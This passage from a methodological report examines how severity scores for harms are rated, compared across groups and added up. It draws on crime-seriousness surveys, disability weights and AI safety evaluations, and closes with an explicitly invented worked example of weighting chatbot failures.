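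As in Baltimore, most disagreement was between individuals rather than between social groups. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, while race, religion and income had no clear separate effect. Raters' characteristics explained 2.3 per cent of the variation, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of online abuse.

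Similar averages among men and women, or liberals and conservatives, do not show that people agree. The average for a contested prompt may be 50 because most people chose about 50 or because half chose 10 and half chose 90. In the second case, a model that treats the prompt as moderately harmful satisfies almost nobody. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted ratings significantly better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters, which would not happen if the disagreement were only noise.

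PluriHarms cannot show whether people in different countries agree, because all the raters came from one online recruitment service. It also does not show how people would rate the consequences of a reply. Someone who rates a prompt has to guess what the user wants and what the model will answer, and both guesses add disagreement that a full case description would remove.

### Which figure to publish

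The right measure of agreement depends on how the scores will be used. A team that uses severity scores only to order a queue of incidents needs a rank correlation within each category of harm. A team that adds scores or multiplies them by probabilities needs to know how far the ratios between scores differ from group to group, which a correlation does not measure.

Suppose raters in two countries score model outputs. On logarithmic scales their scores have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 0.6. Over a month, one model produces a single grave output and another produces 20 minor ones, and severities can be added:

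| | Grave output | Minor output | First model's total | Second model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the first country | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Raters in the second country | 15.8 | 1 | 15.8 | 20 |

The first model is five times as harmful as the second according to the first country's scores, but slightly less harmful according to the second country's. Reporting only the correlation would make the raters appear to agree perfectly.

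The main measure of agreement should therefore be the typical factor by which two groups' scores for the same case differ, calculated separately for each category of harm. If one group gives a leaked medical record 20 and another gives it 50, the factor is 2.5. The evaluator can publish the median factor and the share of cases where the factor is above 2, as Nomura and colleagues did for Japan. If the scores have no outside anchor, the evaluator should first divide each group's scores by that group's geometric mean for the full list of cases. Otherwise a group that uses larger numbers throughout would seem to disagree about every case.

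Two other figures would help readers interpret the factor. The first is the slope on logarithmic scales, which shows whether one group's ratios are consistently wider. An evaluator can allow for this difference by repeating the calculation with each group's scores. The second is the average correlation between two individual raters, which, given with the number of raters, shows how much of the agreement comes from averaging. In Baltimore, the average correlation between two raters was 0.311, while the correlation between the two groups was 0.897.

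## Adding scores up

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton asked whether one homicide equals ten petty thefts, or 100, or 1,000. Gottfredson opens his study of offence seriousness with this question and with Merton's view that nobody could answer it because social problems have no strict common denominator. Severity scores seem to provide one. In the 1977 US survey, a fatal stabbing scored 35.7 and a $10 theft 1.7, so if the scores are additive, one killing equals 21 thefts. The survey includes enough related crimes to check whether they are.

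### Twenty deaths and ten thefts

Each row of this table compares several small crimes with one large crime that does the same total harm:

| Total harm | Score for one small crime | Sum of the small crimes | Score for the large crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths from bombs | 43.9 | 878 | 72.1 |
| 20 deaths from polluted water | 19.9 | 398 | 39.1 |
| 20 mild illnesses from polluted water | 6.9 | 138 | 19.7 |
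| $10,000 stolen, $1,000 at a time | 6.9 | 69 | 10.9 |

The sums are 6 to 12 times the scores people gave to the large crimes. For the bombs, part of the gap arises because the sum counts 20 bombs instead of one. Planting a bomb that injures nobody scored 24.5, which is 19.4 less than planting one that kills one person. If each death added 19.4, one bomb that killed 20 people would score 412.5, still almost six times its actual score.

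The gap also can't come only from people seeing different lists of crimes. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, a few items appeared on all 12 questionnaires, including the fatal stabbing and the bomb that killed 20. The same people therefore rated both, and on average they rated 20 deaths only twice as high as one.

Raters might have felt that 20 deaths were 20 times as bad as one but used too narrow a range of numbers. If so, raising all the scores to some power would make them add up correctly. But the power required is about 6 for the bombs, 5 for the thefts, 4.4 for the deaths from pollution and 2.9 for the illnesses, so no single correction fits all four. Differences between the lists may account for some of that spread.

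Much of the gap arises because interviewers asked how serious a crime was, and planting one bomb is one crime however many people it kills. Someone can consistently believe that a bomber who kills 20 people is about twice as wicked as a bomber who kills one, and that 20 deaths are 20 times as great a loss as one death. The scores are closer to ratings of wickedness, but an analyst who adds them up needs ratings of loss.

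Adding the scores then produces results that hardly anyone would accept. A swindler who takes $10 each from 1,000 people would score 1,000 × 1.7 = 1,700 points, while one who takes $10,000 from a single victim would score 10.9. Yet the single victim may lose a year's savings, and most of the thousand would barely notice. Theft scores rise much more slowly than the sum stolen, so adding them always makes a loss look worse when more people share it. An evaluator could avoid this by using a person trade-off, asking how many people would each have to lose $10 for the harm to be as bad as one person losing $10,000.

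### Are two offences twice as bad as one?

In a 1974 study by the British researchers Pease, Ireson and Thorpe, 31.8 per cent of 286 people judged two offences of the same type to be exactly twice as serious as one, 48.2 per cent said less than twice, and 19.9 per cent said more than twice. When Wagner and Pease repeated the exercise in 1978 with 222 people, 18 per cent chose exactly twice and 75.2 per cent chose less. They concluded that offence seriousness is not additive.

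The Bureau of Justice Statistics report, which defends its authors' own scale, objects that these percentages do not show how far the answers were from double. That is a fair objection to using the studies to correct a total. But random errors around double should have produced about as many high answers as low ones, and in the second study low answers outnumbered high ones by 11 to 1.

Wellford and Wiatrowski reached the opposite conclusion in 1975. They had 118 students at Florida State University rate complex crimes, such as a robbery with an injury, and rate the components separately. The direct ratings correlated at 0.969 with the sums of the component ratings, and the line relating them had a slope of 0.945.

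Wagner and Pease objected that a correlation was the wrong test. They had a point, since the correlation would be perfect even if every sum were double the direct rating. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report compares ratios instead, dividing each set of scores by its score for the least serious event. This also hides any constant multiple, such as a doubling, because it cancels out. Even so, one event was 16.3 times as serious as the least serious one when students rated it directly and 37.3 times as serious when the researchers added the scores of its parts.

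The studies also tested different kinds of addition. Pease and his colleagues asked about the same offence committed twice, while Wellford and Wiatrowski combined different elements of one event. People may add the seriousness of an injury to that of a theft fairly accurately and still count a second theft for less than the first.

### Money matters less beside an injury

Gottfredson, Young and Laufer examined how elements combine in a 1980 experiment with 159 students at Johns Hopkins University. The students rated seven kinds of offence on an 11-point scale, with losses from $5 to $10,000. By the published equations, raising the loss from the lowest to the highest sum multiplied the rating for a simple theft by 2.4 and for a robbery by 1.4. The same increase raised the rating by less than 1 per cent for a robbery in which the victim died.

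The scale exaggerated this pattern. The fatal robbery already scored about 10.5 out of 11 when the robber took $5, which left almost no room for the money to count. But the national survey found a similar pattern with free numbers, which have no upper limit:

| Event in the 1977 survey | Sum of the parts | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery of $10 by force, victim goes to hospital | 11.9 + 1.7 = 13.6 | 14.6 |
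| Robbery of $1,000 by force, victim goes to hospital | 11.9 + 6.9 = 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Kidnapping with a ransom of $1,000 | 21.2 + 6.9 = 28.1 | 24.5 |

The survey report has a chapter on this problem. It fits lines showing how the score rose with the sum stolen, both for theft alone and for theft combined with other crimes. A thousandfold increase in the sum, from $10 to $10,000, multiplied the score by about 6.3 for a simple theft, 1.4 for a theft with an injury that needed hospital treatment, and 1.1 for a kidnapping. According to the report, simple additivity fails but causes little error in practice. For a kidnapping with a loss of $10,000, adding the parts gives 32.9 instead of 25.6, and this was the largest error in the report's comparison. Such large losses are also rare. In police records for young people born in 1958 in Philadelphia, 98 per cent of simple thefts involved less than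 $1,000.

Their evidence is thin, because some of the lines rest on only two or three sums of money. They also report that the sums and the fitted scores correlate above 0.96, but both rise steadily with the amount stolen, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. Still, an error of 29 per cent is tolerable for many purposes. The chapter does not test adding up harm to many victims, where the error for the bomb was almost sixfold. An evaluator can more safely add a small loss to an injury in one case than add up scores for events that harm different numbers of people.

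### How health researchers add

A DALY total adds up the healthy years that everyone has lost, so the burden of disease studies don't have to ask anyone how bad 20 deaths are. Twenty deaths count 20 times as much as one if the victims had the same life expectancy. Researchers chose this rule in advance, so a survey in which people rated 20 deaths only twice as bad as one would not refute it.

The rule can still produce totals that people reject. Tooth decay with symptoms has a weight of 0.010, so 100 people who have it for a year count as losing as much healthy life as one person who dies a year early. Some raters in the trade-off studies would reject this equivalence because they held that no number of mild complaints could equal a grave one. Anyone who adds DALYs assumes that enough mild complaints can, though the rule at least counts every victim equally.

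Two illnesses in the same person need a different rule. Weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would add up to 1.1, which is worse than death. Health researchers instead multiply the shares of health that remain:

- combined weight = 1 − (1 − first weight) × (1 − second weight)

If a person has two illnesses with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, they keep 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of full health, so the combined weight is 0.44 rather than the 0.5 that adding them would give. The second weight applies only to the health that remains after the first, so the combined weight can never exceed 1.

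This formula assumes that neither condition makes the other harder to live with. The 2013 weights for blindness (0.187) and complete hearing loss (0.215) combine to 0.36, less than their sum of 0.40. But blind people rely on hearing to get around and to talk to others, so losing both senses may well be worse than the sum. Researchers who care about a particular combination would do better to describe it as a single condition and have people rate that.

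If the scale runs from no harm to a fixed worst point, an evaluator can combine the harms that one model reply does to one user by multiplication, then add the results across users. Multiplication does not work for scores with no upper limit, because it requires subtracting each score from 1 to get a share, and subtracting 35.7 from 1 does not give one.

### When weights make no difference

Even if severity scores can be added, the weighted total may carry no more information than a plain count, as Blumstein found for the FBI's index in 1974. He multiplied the yearly counts for the seven offence types by their average seriousness scores and compared the sum with the unweighted total. The two totals had a correlation of 0.9994 from 1960 to 1972. Recorded crime rose steeply in those years, so almost any two ways of totalling it would have risen together. But Hindelang reported the same year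 that weighting also barely changed the ranking of states and counties, which a shared upward trend can't explain. Epperlein and Nienstedt later repeated Blumstein's analysis on Arizona data to address his critics, and their results supported him.

Minor offences can dominate the total because they are so common. Suppose a city has 10,000 thefts with a weight of 2 each and 50 killings with a weight of 36 each. The thefts contribute 20,000 points and the killings 1,800. A 10 per cent increase in thefts would raise the index by 9 per cent, more than the 8 per cent rise if killings doubled.

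This depends on how far apart the weights are. Based on English sentencing data, a murder is about 610 times as serious as a shoplifting offence. If a theft counts as 1 and a killing as 610, doubling the killings raises the same city's index by 75 per cent, and a 10 per cent increase in thefts raises it by 2.5 per cent. Blumstein's result is therefore partly due to the use of survey scores, which put killings and thefts unusually close together.

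Wellford and Wiatrowski pointed out that his test was also limited because he gave every robbery the same average weight. If robbers had begun to shoot their victims more often, neither of his totals would have shown it, but scoring each event separately would have.

Stanley Turner made a broader reply in his introduction to a 1978 reprint of *The Measurement of Delinquency*. He argued that few officials have to decide whether crime in the whole country is rising. Most decisions in criminal justice concern individual cases, such as which of two defendants to prosecute first. A prosecutor's office can handle only so many cases at once, so their number stays fixed while their seriousness varies. Martin Gold's study of hidden delinquency in Flint, Michigan, supports Turner. Gold found no difference in how often two groups of boys from different social backgrounds offended, but one group's offences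 were more serious.

Blumstein and Turner can both be right, because they were discussing different uses of severity scores. An AI developer that tracks total harm from one chatbot each month may find that the severity-weighted total rises and falls with the plain count of failures, as long as the mix of failures stays the same. Its staff would still need severity scores to choose which failure to fix first.

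### Averages and worst replies

Evaluators often report a model's average severity instead of a total, but an average can hide rare but severe harms. Suppose one model gives 100 replies with a severity of 2 each, while another gives 98 harmless replies and two with a severity of 100. Both average 2. The average of the worst five replies is 2 for the first model and 40 for the second.

Financial analysts call this kind of figure conditional value at risk. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied it to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, which answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 1 on bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four scores with the same formula that health researchers use for several illnesses, then took a logarithm:

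- log-risk = −ln(1 − combined score)

The logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 have log-risks of 0.36 and 0.22, which add up to 0.58, the log-risk of the combined score of 0.44. These are some of the results, where the worst 5 per cent means about 45 prompts for each model:

| Model | Average log-risk | Average for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
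| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

In the main table of Abhishek and colleagues' paper, average and worst-case scores rank the 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places. No two models with similar averages have worst-case scores anywhere near twofold apart. The table therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that averages conceal large differences in worst-case behaviour, and that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Worst-case scores could matter more on prompts that can lead to deaths, where a few replies might cause most of the harm.

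The logarithm also magnifies small differences between scores near 1. Moving a combined score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-risk, as much as moving it from 0 to 0.9. The worst-case figures therefore depend heavily on whether a judge gives a very bad reply 0.99 or 0.999, and no judge is likely to make that distinction reliably. The formula may also count some harms twice, since a racist reply is likely to score highly for both bias and unfairness. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that treating the four scores as independent is a rough approximation. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the judges, and it ranked as the safest model.

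One of their recommendations does not depend on these details. A developer can set a limit on the average score of the worst 5 per cent, rule out any model above it, and compare the rest on other grounds. If the developer has only ordered levels, it can set the limit on the 95th percentile instead, which requires no averaging.

### Measures that claim to use only order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank types of AI harm without assuming anything about the distances between severity levels. They argue that numerical severity scores for incidents are often arbitrary and annotators disagree about them, but that people can still rank harms by severity.

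Their measure, AIH, adapts the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a country's income is divided. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, explain the calculation. For each type of harm, they plot the share of incidents at or below each severity level against the rank of that level, and AIH is the area under the curve. The ranks are equally spaced. With six levels from 0 to 5, the area works out as:

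- AIH = (average level + 0.5) / 6

AIH is therefore the ordinary average on a different scale and, like the Delphi study's mean severity, it assumes equal steps between levels. Vei and colleagues note that, for ordered data, AIH is a linear transformation of an earlier index that averages ranks.

Giudici and colleagues calculated AIH for 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Malicious content had the highest score for direct harm (0.359) and environmental harm the lowest (0.250). An average level of 1 gives exactly 0.25, so almost every incident must have had the lowest rating for environmental harm. The score mostly reflects how many incidents involved a type of harm at all. Even for financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only ten at level 5. The ranking also depends on which incidents are counted. *AI Harmonics*, which used a different database, had identified political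 and physical harms as the most urgent, but harm to democracy and physical harm came sixth and seventh out of ten in the MIT data.

The 2026 paper then goes beyond AIH by combining three ratings of each harm in the MIT data, for direct effects, indirect effects and effects inferred from the report. The researchers did this by extending the Gini index, which measures inequality, to several variables at once. Environmental harm moves from last place to first on this index, with a score of 0.461.

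The reversal occurs because the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels. If every incident were at the same level on all three ratings, the formula would give 0.462, whether that level was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scores almost exactly 0.462 because nearly all its ratings are negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest it may help identify harms that deserve closer examination. A regulator who followed that suggestion would start with environmental harm, which these incidents hardly ever caused.

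### Reporting each level

The Bureau of Justice Statistics report concedes that the easiest way to avoid the problems of a total is to publish its components separately, although its authors still wanted a single figure for the public. For AI outputs, the components can be the numbers of replies that reach each severity level. Suppose three models each answer the same 10,000 prompts:

| Replies at this level or worse | Model A | Model B | Model C |
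|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 120 | 150 | 60 |
| Serious | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Grave | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Model A has fewer replies than Model B in every row, so it is safer under any set of weights that rises with severity. This comparison uses only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

Models A and C can't be ranked this way, because C has fewer harmful replies in total but more grave ones. Subtracting each row from the one above gives A 110 slight, 9 serious and 1 grave, and gives C 48 slight, 9 serious and 3 grave. C therefore has two more grave replies and 62 fewer slight ones. If the harms can be added, C is worse when a grave reply is more than 31 times as bad as a slight one. The evaluator can publish this threshold of 31 beside the table. Readers who think a grave reply might kill someone and a slight one merely annoys can easily choose A, even without knowing whether the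 true ratio is 1,000 or 100,000.

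## Building a severity score for model outputs: a worked example

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a chatbot that fail in different ways, and asks a small team to score how bad the failures are. The project is invented, and so are all its figures, except where a named study supplies them. Testing has turned up eight kinds of harmful output:

- a rude reply
- wrong opening hours, which send someone on a wasted trip
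- a racist insult
- a medical record shown to a stranger
- a scam message, which costs its victim a month's income
- a wrong dose, which puts someone in hospital for two nights
- advice to stop taking tablets, which leads to a disabling stroke
- a wrong dose, which leads to a death

### One definition and two descriptions

The team first defines severity as how much worse off people are because of what happened, regardless of who caused it or how likely it was.

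This definition covers money and distress as well as health. A hospital might prefer a narrower one. The physicians who rated treatments for *First, do NOHARM* were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, but under that rule the scam would score almost nothing. The definition doesn't consider whether an output is legal. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of models across languages and cultures, describes the top of its five severity levels as "critical / illegal", so on that scale the same reply could score differently in two countries with different laws.

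Every case description then states who is affected, what happens to them, how long it lasts and how it ends. Two of them read in full:

- A 40-year-old office worker had treatment for depression two years ago. A stranger in another city sees her medical record by mistake and does not pass it on. She finds out, sleeps badly for two weeks, and then stops worrying about it.
- A 60-year-old man takes tablets for high blood pressure. He reads that he no longer needs them and stops. He has a stroke. His speech recovers, but his right arm and leg stay weak for the rest of his life and he cannot go back to work.

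Neither description mentions a chatbot, because raters who distrust AI might judge the harm more severely. The descriptions of the rude reply and the racist insult do have to name the source, because an insult from a machine may hurt less than one from a person.

The team writes five descriptions of each kind of harm except death, varying the person and the details. It then asks people who have been through something similar to correct the descriptions. Kim and colleagues went further for their test of disability harms. They held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and gave disabled contributors a veto over which categories of harm to include.

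### Two questions for the raters

Raters see two descriptions at a time and answer "In which case was more harm done?" The team uses paired comparison to order the harms because raters need no practice with numbers. The team leaves death out of the pairs because nearly everyone would choose it as the greater harm, making its estimated distance from the other harms unreliable.

The wording also affects whose harm raters consider. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked raters separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it might be to others. The team's question concerns only the person in the description, so a rater who would not be bothered by an insult should still consider how that person took it.

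Three person trade-offs then tie the scale to death. Raters imagine that a company can make only one of two repairs, and say how many people the second must protect for both to be equally worthwhile:

- preventing one death, or preventing disabling strokes
- preventing one death, or preventing two-night hospital stays
- preventing one two-night hospital stay, or preventing leaks of a medical record

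Raters may also answer "no number would be enough" or "I would not choose on this basis". If more than a third choose either answer, the team replaces the question with one about two harms that are closer in severity.

Other projects should choose differently. A team that only needs to decide which incident to handle first can skip the trade-offs. If all the harms are financial losses, the amounts lost may be enough. Magnitude estimation suits raters who have time to practise and cases with no obvious worst point. With thousands of cases and a few experts, direct ratings against written definitions are more practical. It helps to ask for a short reason with each label, as Lopez and colleagues did.

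### How many raters, and from where

Recent projects have used very different numbers:

| Project | Raters | Items rated | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100 members of the public | 150 prompts | 100 |
| *Whose View of Safety?* | 636 members of the public | About 1,000 images with their prompts | About 32 |
| *First, do NOHARM* | 29 physicians | 4,249 treatment options | 3 |
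| Kim and colleagues | 4 people with experience of disability | 525 replies | 2 |

Three to five ratings per item are common, and often too few. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated one model that matched the raters and another with 30 per cent of its answers scrambled. Telling the two apart took 5,000 ratings when they compared only the most common verdict on each conversation, but 1,000 when they compared the full spread of ratings, with 100 raters per conversation. When 20 per cent of the answers were scrambled, comparing the most common verdicts could not separate the models even with 50,000 ratings.

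They also found that results look more certain than they are if the analysis ignores which answers came from the same person. The team therefore gives every rater a permanent number.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) recommends sampling from all four quarters of a map that sorts countries by how traditional or secular their values are, and by whether people put more weight on survival or self-expression. The worked example chooses its countries this way. In most of the paper's datasets, roughly 10 per cent of items would probably count as unsafe in only one quarter, so a survey that left out that quarter would miss them. In the one dataset about severity, this was true of only 2 of 66 items. Cultural background explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between raters on average, so a survey that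 covers a wide range of countries still needs a large sample in each.

The team recruits 300 people each in Sweden, Bulgaria, Egypt and Mexico. It records where they have lived longest, which Saakyan and colleagues consider a better guide to culture than current residence. It does not use language models to fill gaps in the sample, because the models in their study could not reliably predict each quarter's verdicts.

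Each person judges 30 pairs and answers the three trade-off questions in about 20 minutes. At $15 an hour, 1,200 people cost $6,000, before translation and recruitment fees. Li and colleagues paid the same rate, and their median rater took 65 minutes, so their 15,000 ratings would have cost about $1,600. For distressing material, the team can copy Kim and colleagues, who capped sessions at 60 to 90 minutes and let raters skip categories that upset them.

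### From percentages to weights

The full calculation fits a Bradley-Terry model to every pair. To keep the arithmetic short, this table uses one description of each kind and only the comparisons between neighbours:

| Case | Share who judged it worse than the case above | Scale value | Weight | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | | 0 | 0.00002 | 55,000 |
| Wasted trip | 60% | 0.41 | 0.00004 | 24,000 |
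| Racist insult | 74% | 1.45 | 0.0003 | 3,100 |
| Leaked medical record | 66% | 2.11 | 0.0012 | 830 |
| Loss of a month's income | 64% | 2.69 | 0.0038 | 260 |
| Two nights in hospital | 62% | 3.18 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Disabling stroke | 91% | 5.49 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Death | Not asked | | 1 | 1 |

Each share gives a distance, which is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 for the wasted trip and ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 for the racist insult. The unrounded distances add up to a total of 1.45, to two decimals.

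The model also predicts results for cases that are not neighbours. The hospital stay is 1.07 units above the leaked record, so about 74 per cent of raters should judge it worse. If 90 per cent actually did, a single scale would describe these judgments poorly, and the team would have to look for a second consideration that raters were using.

The trade-offs supply the weights. The median rater says that preventing 2 strokes or 100 hospital stays is as good as preventing one death, so the weights are 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/100 = 0.01. The team fits the same kind of line as the burden of disease researchers:

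- scale value = a + b × ln(weight / (1 − weight))

For the stroke, the logarithm is 0, so a is 5.49. For the hospital stay it is −4.60, so b is (5.49 − 3.18) / 4.60, or about 0.503. The leaked record has a scale value of 2.11, which gives:

- ln(weight / (1 − weight)) = (2.11 − 5.49) / 0.503 = −6.72
- weight = 0.0012

The team did not use the third trade-off to fit the line, so they can use it as a test. By the table, about 8 leaked records equal one hospital stay. The median rater says 12, which is close enough. If the two figures differed by more than threefold, the team would ask raters more trade-off questions about the milder harms.

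No trade-off covers anything below the leaked record, so the first three weights depend on extending the line. The team should publish them as "below 0.001" and not claim that 55,000 rude replies are as bad as a death.

### Checks that can stop the project

The team sets a limit for each check before it sees any answers. The limits are judgment calls, but setting them early prevents the team from excusing a bad result later.

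| Check | Invented result | Limit | If the result is outside the limit, return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first pair appears again at the end | 76% give the same answer | At least 65% in every country | The wording of the question |
| Countries agree within each kind of harm | Weights differ by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, but 3.4 for racist insults | At most 2 | The case descriptions |
| Slopes between countries | 0.95, 1.05, 1.10 and 0.70 | 0.8 to 1.25 | The trade-offs |
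| 20 people are harmed instead of one | The weight is 6 times as high | At least 10 times | The rule for adding |
| The same facts appear in other words | The weight is 1.4 times as high | At most 2 | The case descriptions |

If one country falls below the limit for repeat answers, the team checks the translation and retests the question on about 50 people. It should not delete everyone who changed an answer, because some pairs are close. If the second attempt also fails, the survey should stop in that country.

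**Agreement within each kind.** The team calculates weights for each country and compares them across the five descriptions of each kind, because an overall figure could hide disagreement within a kind. The four raters in Kim and colleagues' study ranked categories of prompts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But when pairs of them judged whether individual replies were harmful, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 for replies that expressed pity and 0.18 for replies that ignored a disability. For the racist insults, the team first checks whether the insult means the same thing in every language. If the factor stays above 2 after rewriting, the team publishes a separate weight for insults in each country instead of a common one.

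**Slopes.** On logarithmic scales, the team plots each country's weights against those of the other three combined. A slope of 0.7 means that raters in that country judge a stroke to be about 15 times as bad as a hospital stay, compared with 50 times elsewhere. The suggested numbers in the trade-off questions may have caused the difference, so the team repeats those questions with different numbers. If the slope does not change, the difference may be real. The project can continue, but the team has to calculate every result with that country's weights as well.

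In one extra description, 20 people's records leak in the same way. If severity added up across victims, the weight would be 20 × 0.0012 = 0.024, but the paired comparisons put it at 0.007. The team therefore cannot use the comparisons to score events with several victims. It can score each victim separately and add the results, as long as it presents this as its own rule and not as the raters' opinion. If most raters also said in the trade-offs that no number of leaked records could equal a hospital stay, the team should publish only the counts of these harms, without calculating a combined total.

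To test whether wording changes the score, half of the raters read about "private notes on her depression" instead of "her medical record". The reworded case scores 0.17 units higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 1,000 answers for each version. A shift of 0.35 units would have doubled the weight, because each unit on this scale multiplies a small weight by about seven. A language model that helps with the scoring should be tested in a similar way. In *First, do NOHARM*, physicians chose changes to each case that should not have affected the right treatment, yet every model's recommendations got worse.

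### Why the spacing matters

The team has to sort the two models' outputs into the eight kinds before it can use the weights. A language model can do the sorting without judging severity. In *First, do NOHARM*, a language model only matched each recommendation to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80, about the same as the 0.78 between physicians.

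Asking models for the severity numbers is riskier. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for seven types of harm, which took 35 requests per answer. One model's scores for social harm averaged twice the panel's mean, and another's scores for false information averaged 0.4 times the mean. The researchers used the median of the five scores to limit the effect of such differences.

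Suppose Model A gives 100 mild and 2 severe outputs on a set of test prompts, and Model B gives 40 mild and 4 severe ones. A mild output gives a wrong dose that leads to two nights in hospital, and a severe output gives advice that leads to a disabling stroke. If users are equally likely to follow each piece of advice, that probability does not affect which model is worse.

With the survey's weights of 0.01 and 0.5, Model B is worse:

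- Model A: 100 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0
- Model B: 40 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.4

If the developer had instead put the two harms at levels 2 and 5 of a five-level scale and added up the levels, Model A would look more than twice as bad:

- Model A: 100 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 210
- Model B: 40 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 100

Both scales rank the harms in the same order, but a severe output equals 50 mild ones on the survey scale and only 2.5 on the level scale. Model B has 60 fewer mild outputs and 2 more severe ones, so it is worse only if a severe output is more than 30 times as bad as a mild one.

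The survey's answer is not far enough above 30 to settle the matter. This table counts each model's total in mild outputs:

| Source of the weights | Mild outputs equal to one severe output | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey | 50 | 200 | 240 | B |
| The survey, if 4 strokes had equalled a death | 25 | 150 | 140 | A |
| *First, do NOHARM* | 24 | 148 | 136 | A |
| The country with a slope of 0.7 | 15.5 | 131 | 102 | A |
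| Levels 2 and 5 | 2.5 | 105 | 50 | A |

*First, do NOHARM* weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. The researchers tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. This protects the ranking from small errors in the weights, but it does not show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ranking of Models A and B is stable around a ratio of 10 and also around a ratio of 100, but the order at 100 is the reverse of the order at 10.

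Shuffling the levels is not a sufficient test either. Vei and colleagues randomly reordered their severity levels up to five times, and the ranking of harm categories stayed nearly the same. But the levels were equally spaced in every version, so the test could not reveal an error in the spacing.

The best next step is to ask raters directly how many two-night hospital stays are as bad as one disabling stroke. This question does not involve death, and the team only needs to know whether most people's answers are above or below 30. If the answers cluster around 30, or if answers from different countries fall on different sides of it, the developer should not call either model safer based on severity scores.

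### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to repeat the survey and to replace any weight they reject:

- **Case descriptions.** The team should publish all of them in every language, including those that failed a check. *First, do NOHARM* keeps 70 per cent of its cases private so that developers cannot train models on them, but a severity survey does not test models and has no such reason for secrecy.
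- **Raters.** Readers should learn how the team recruited and paid people, where they live, and how many it excluded and why. Saeri and colleagues put all the data from their expert survey online. Kim and colleagues withheld their four raters' answers to protect their privacy, which is less of a problem with 1,200 people if the team removes identifying details.
- **Question wording.** This includes the instructions, the suggested numbers in the trade-offs, and the share of people who refused to name a number.
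- **Spread of ratings.** The team should show the full range of answers and explain how it combined them. *First, do NOHARM* called a harm severe only if all three physicians did. If each physician has an 80 per cent chance of calling a harm severe, that rule labels it severe 51 per cent of the time, while a rule that keeps the worst label does so 99 per cent of the time.
- **Results under rival weights.** The table above belongs in the main report, along with the threshold of 30. So do the counts of each kind of output as a share of all replies. Yuan and colleagues charted severity among unsafe replies in their main text and among all replies in an appendix. Readers need the second chart to see how often a user would meet a severe reply.
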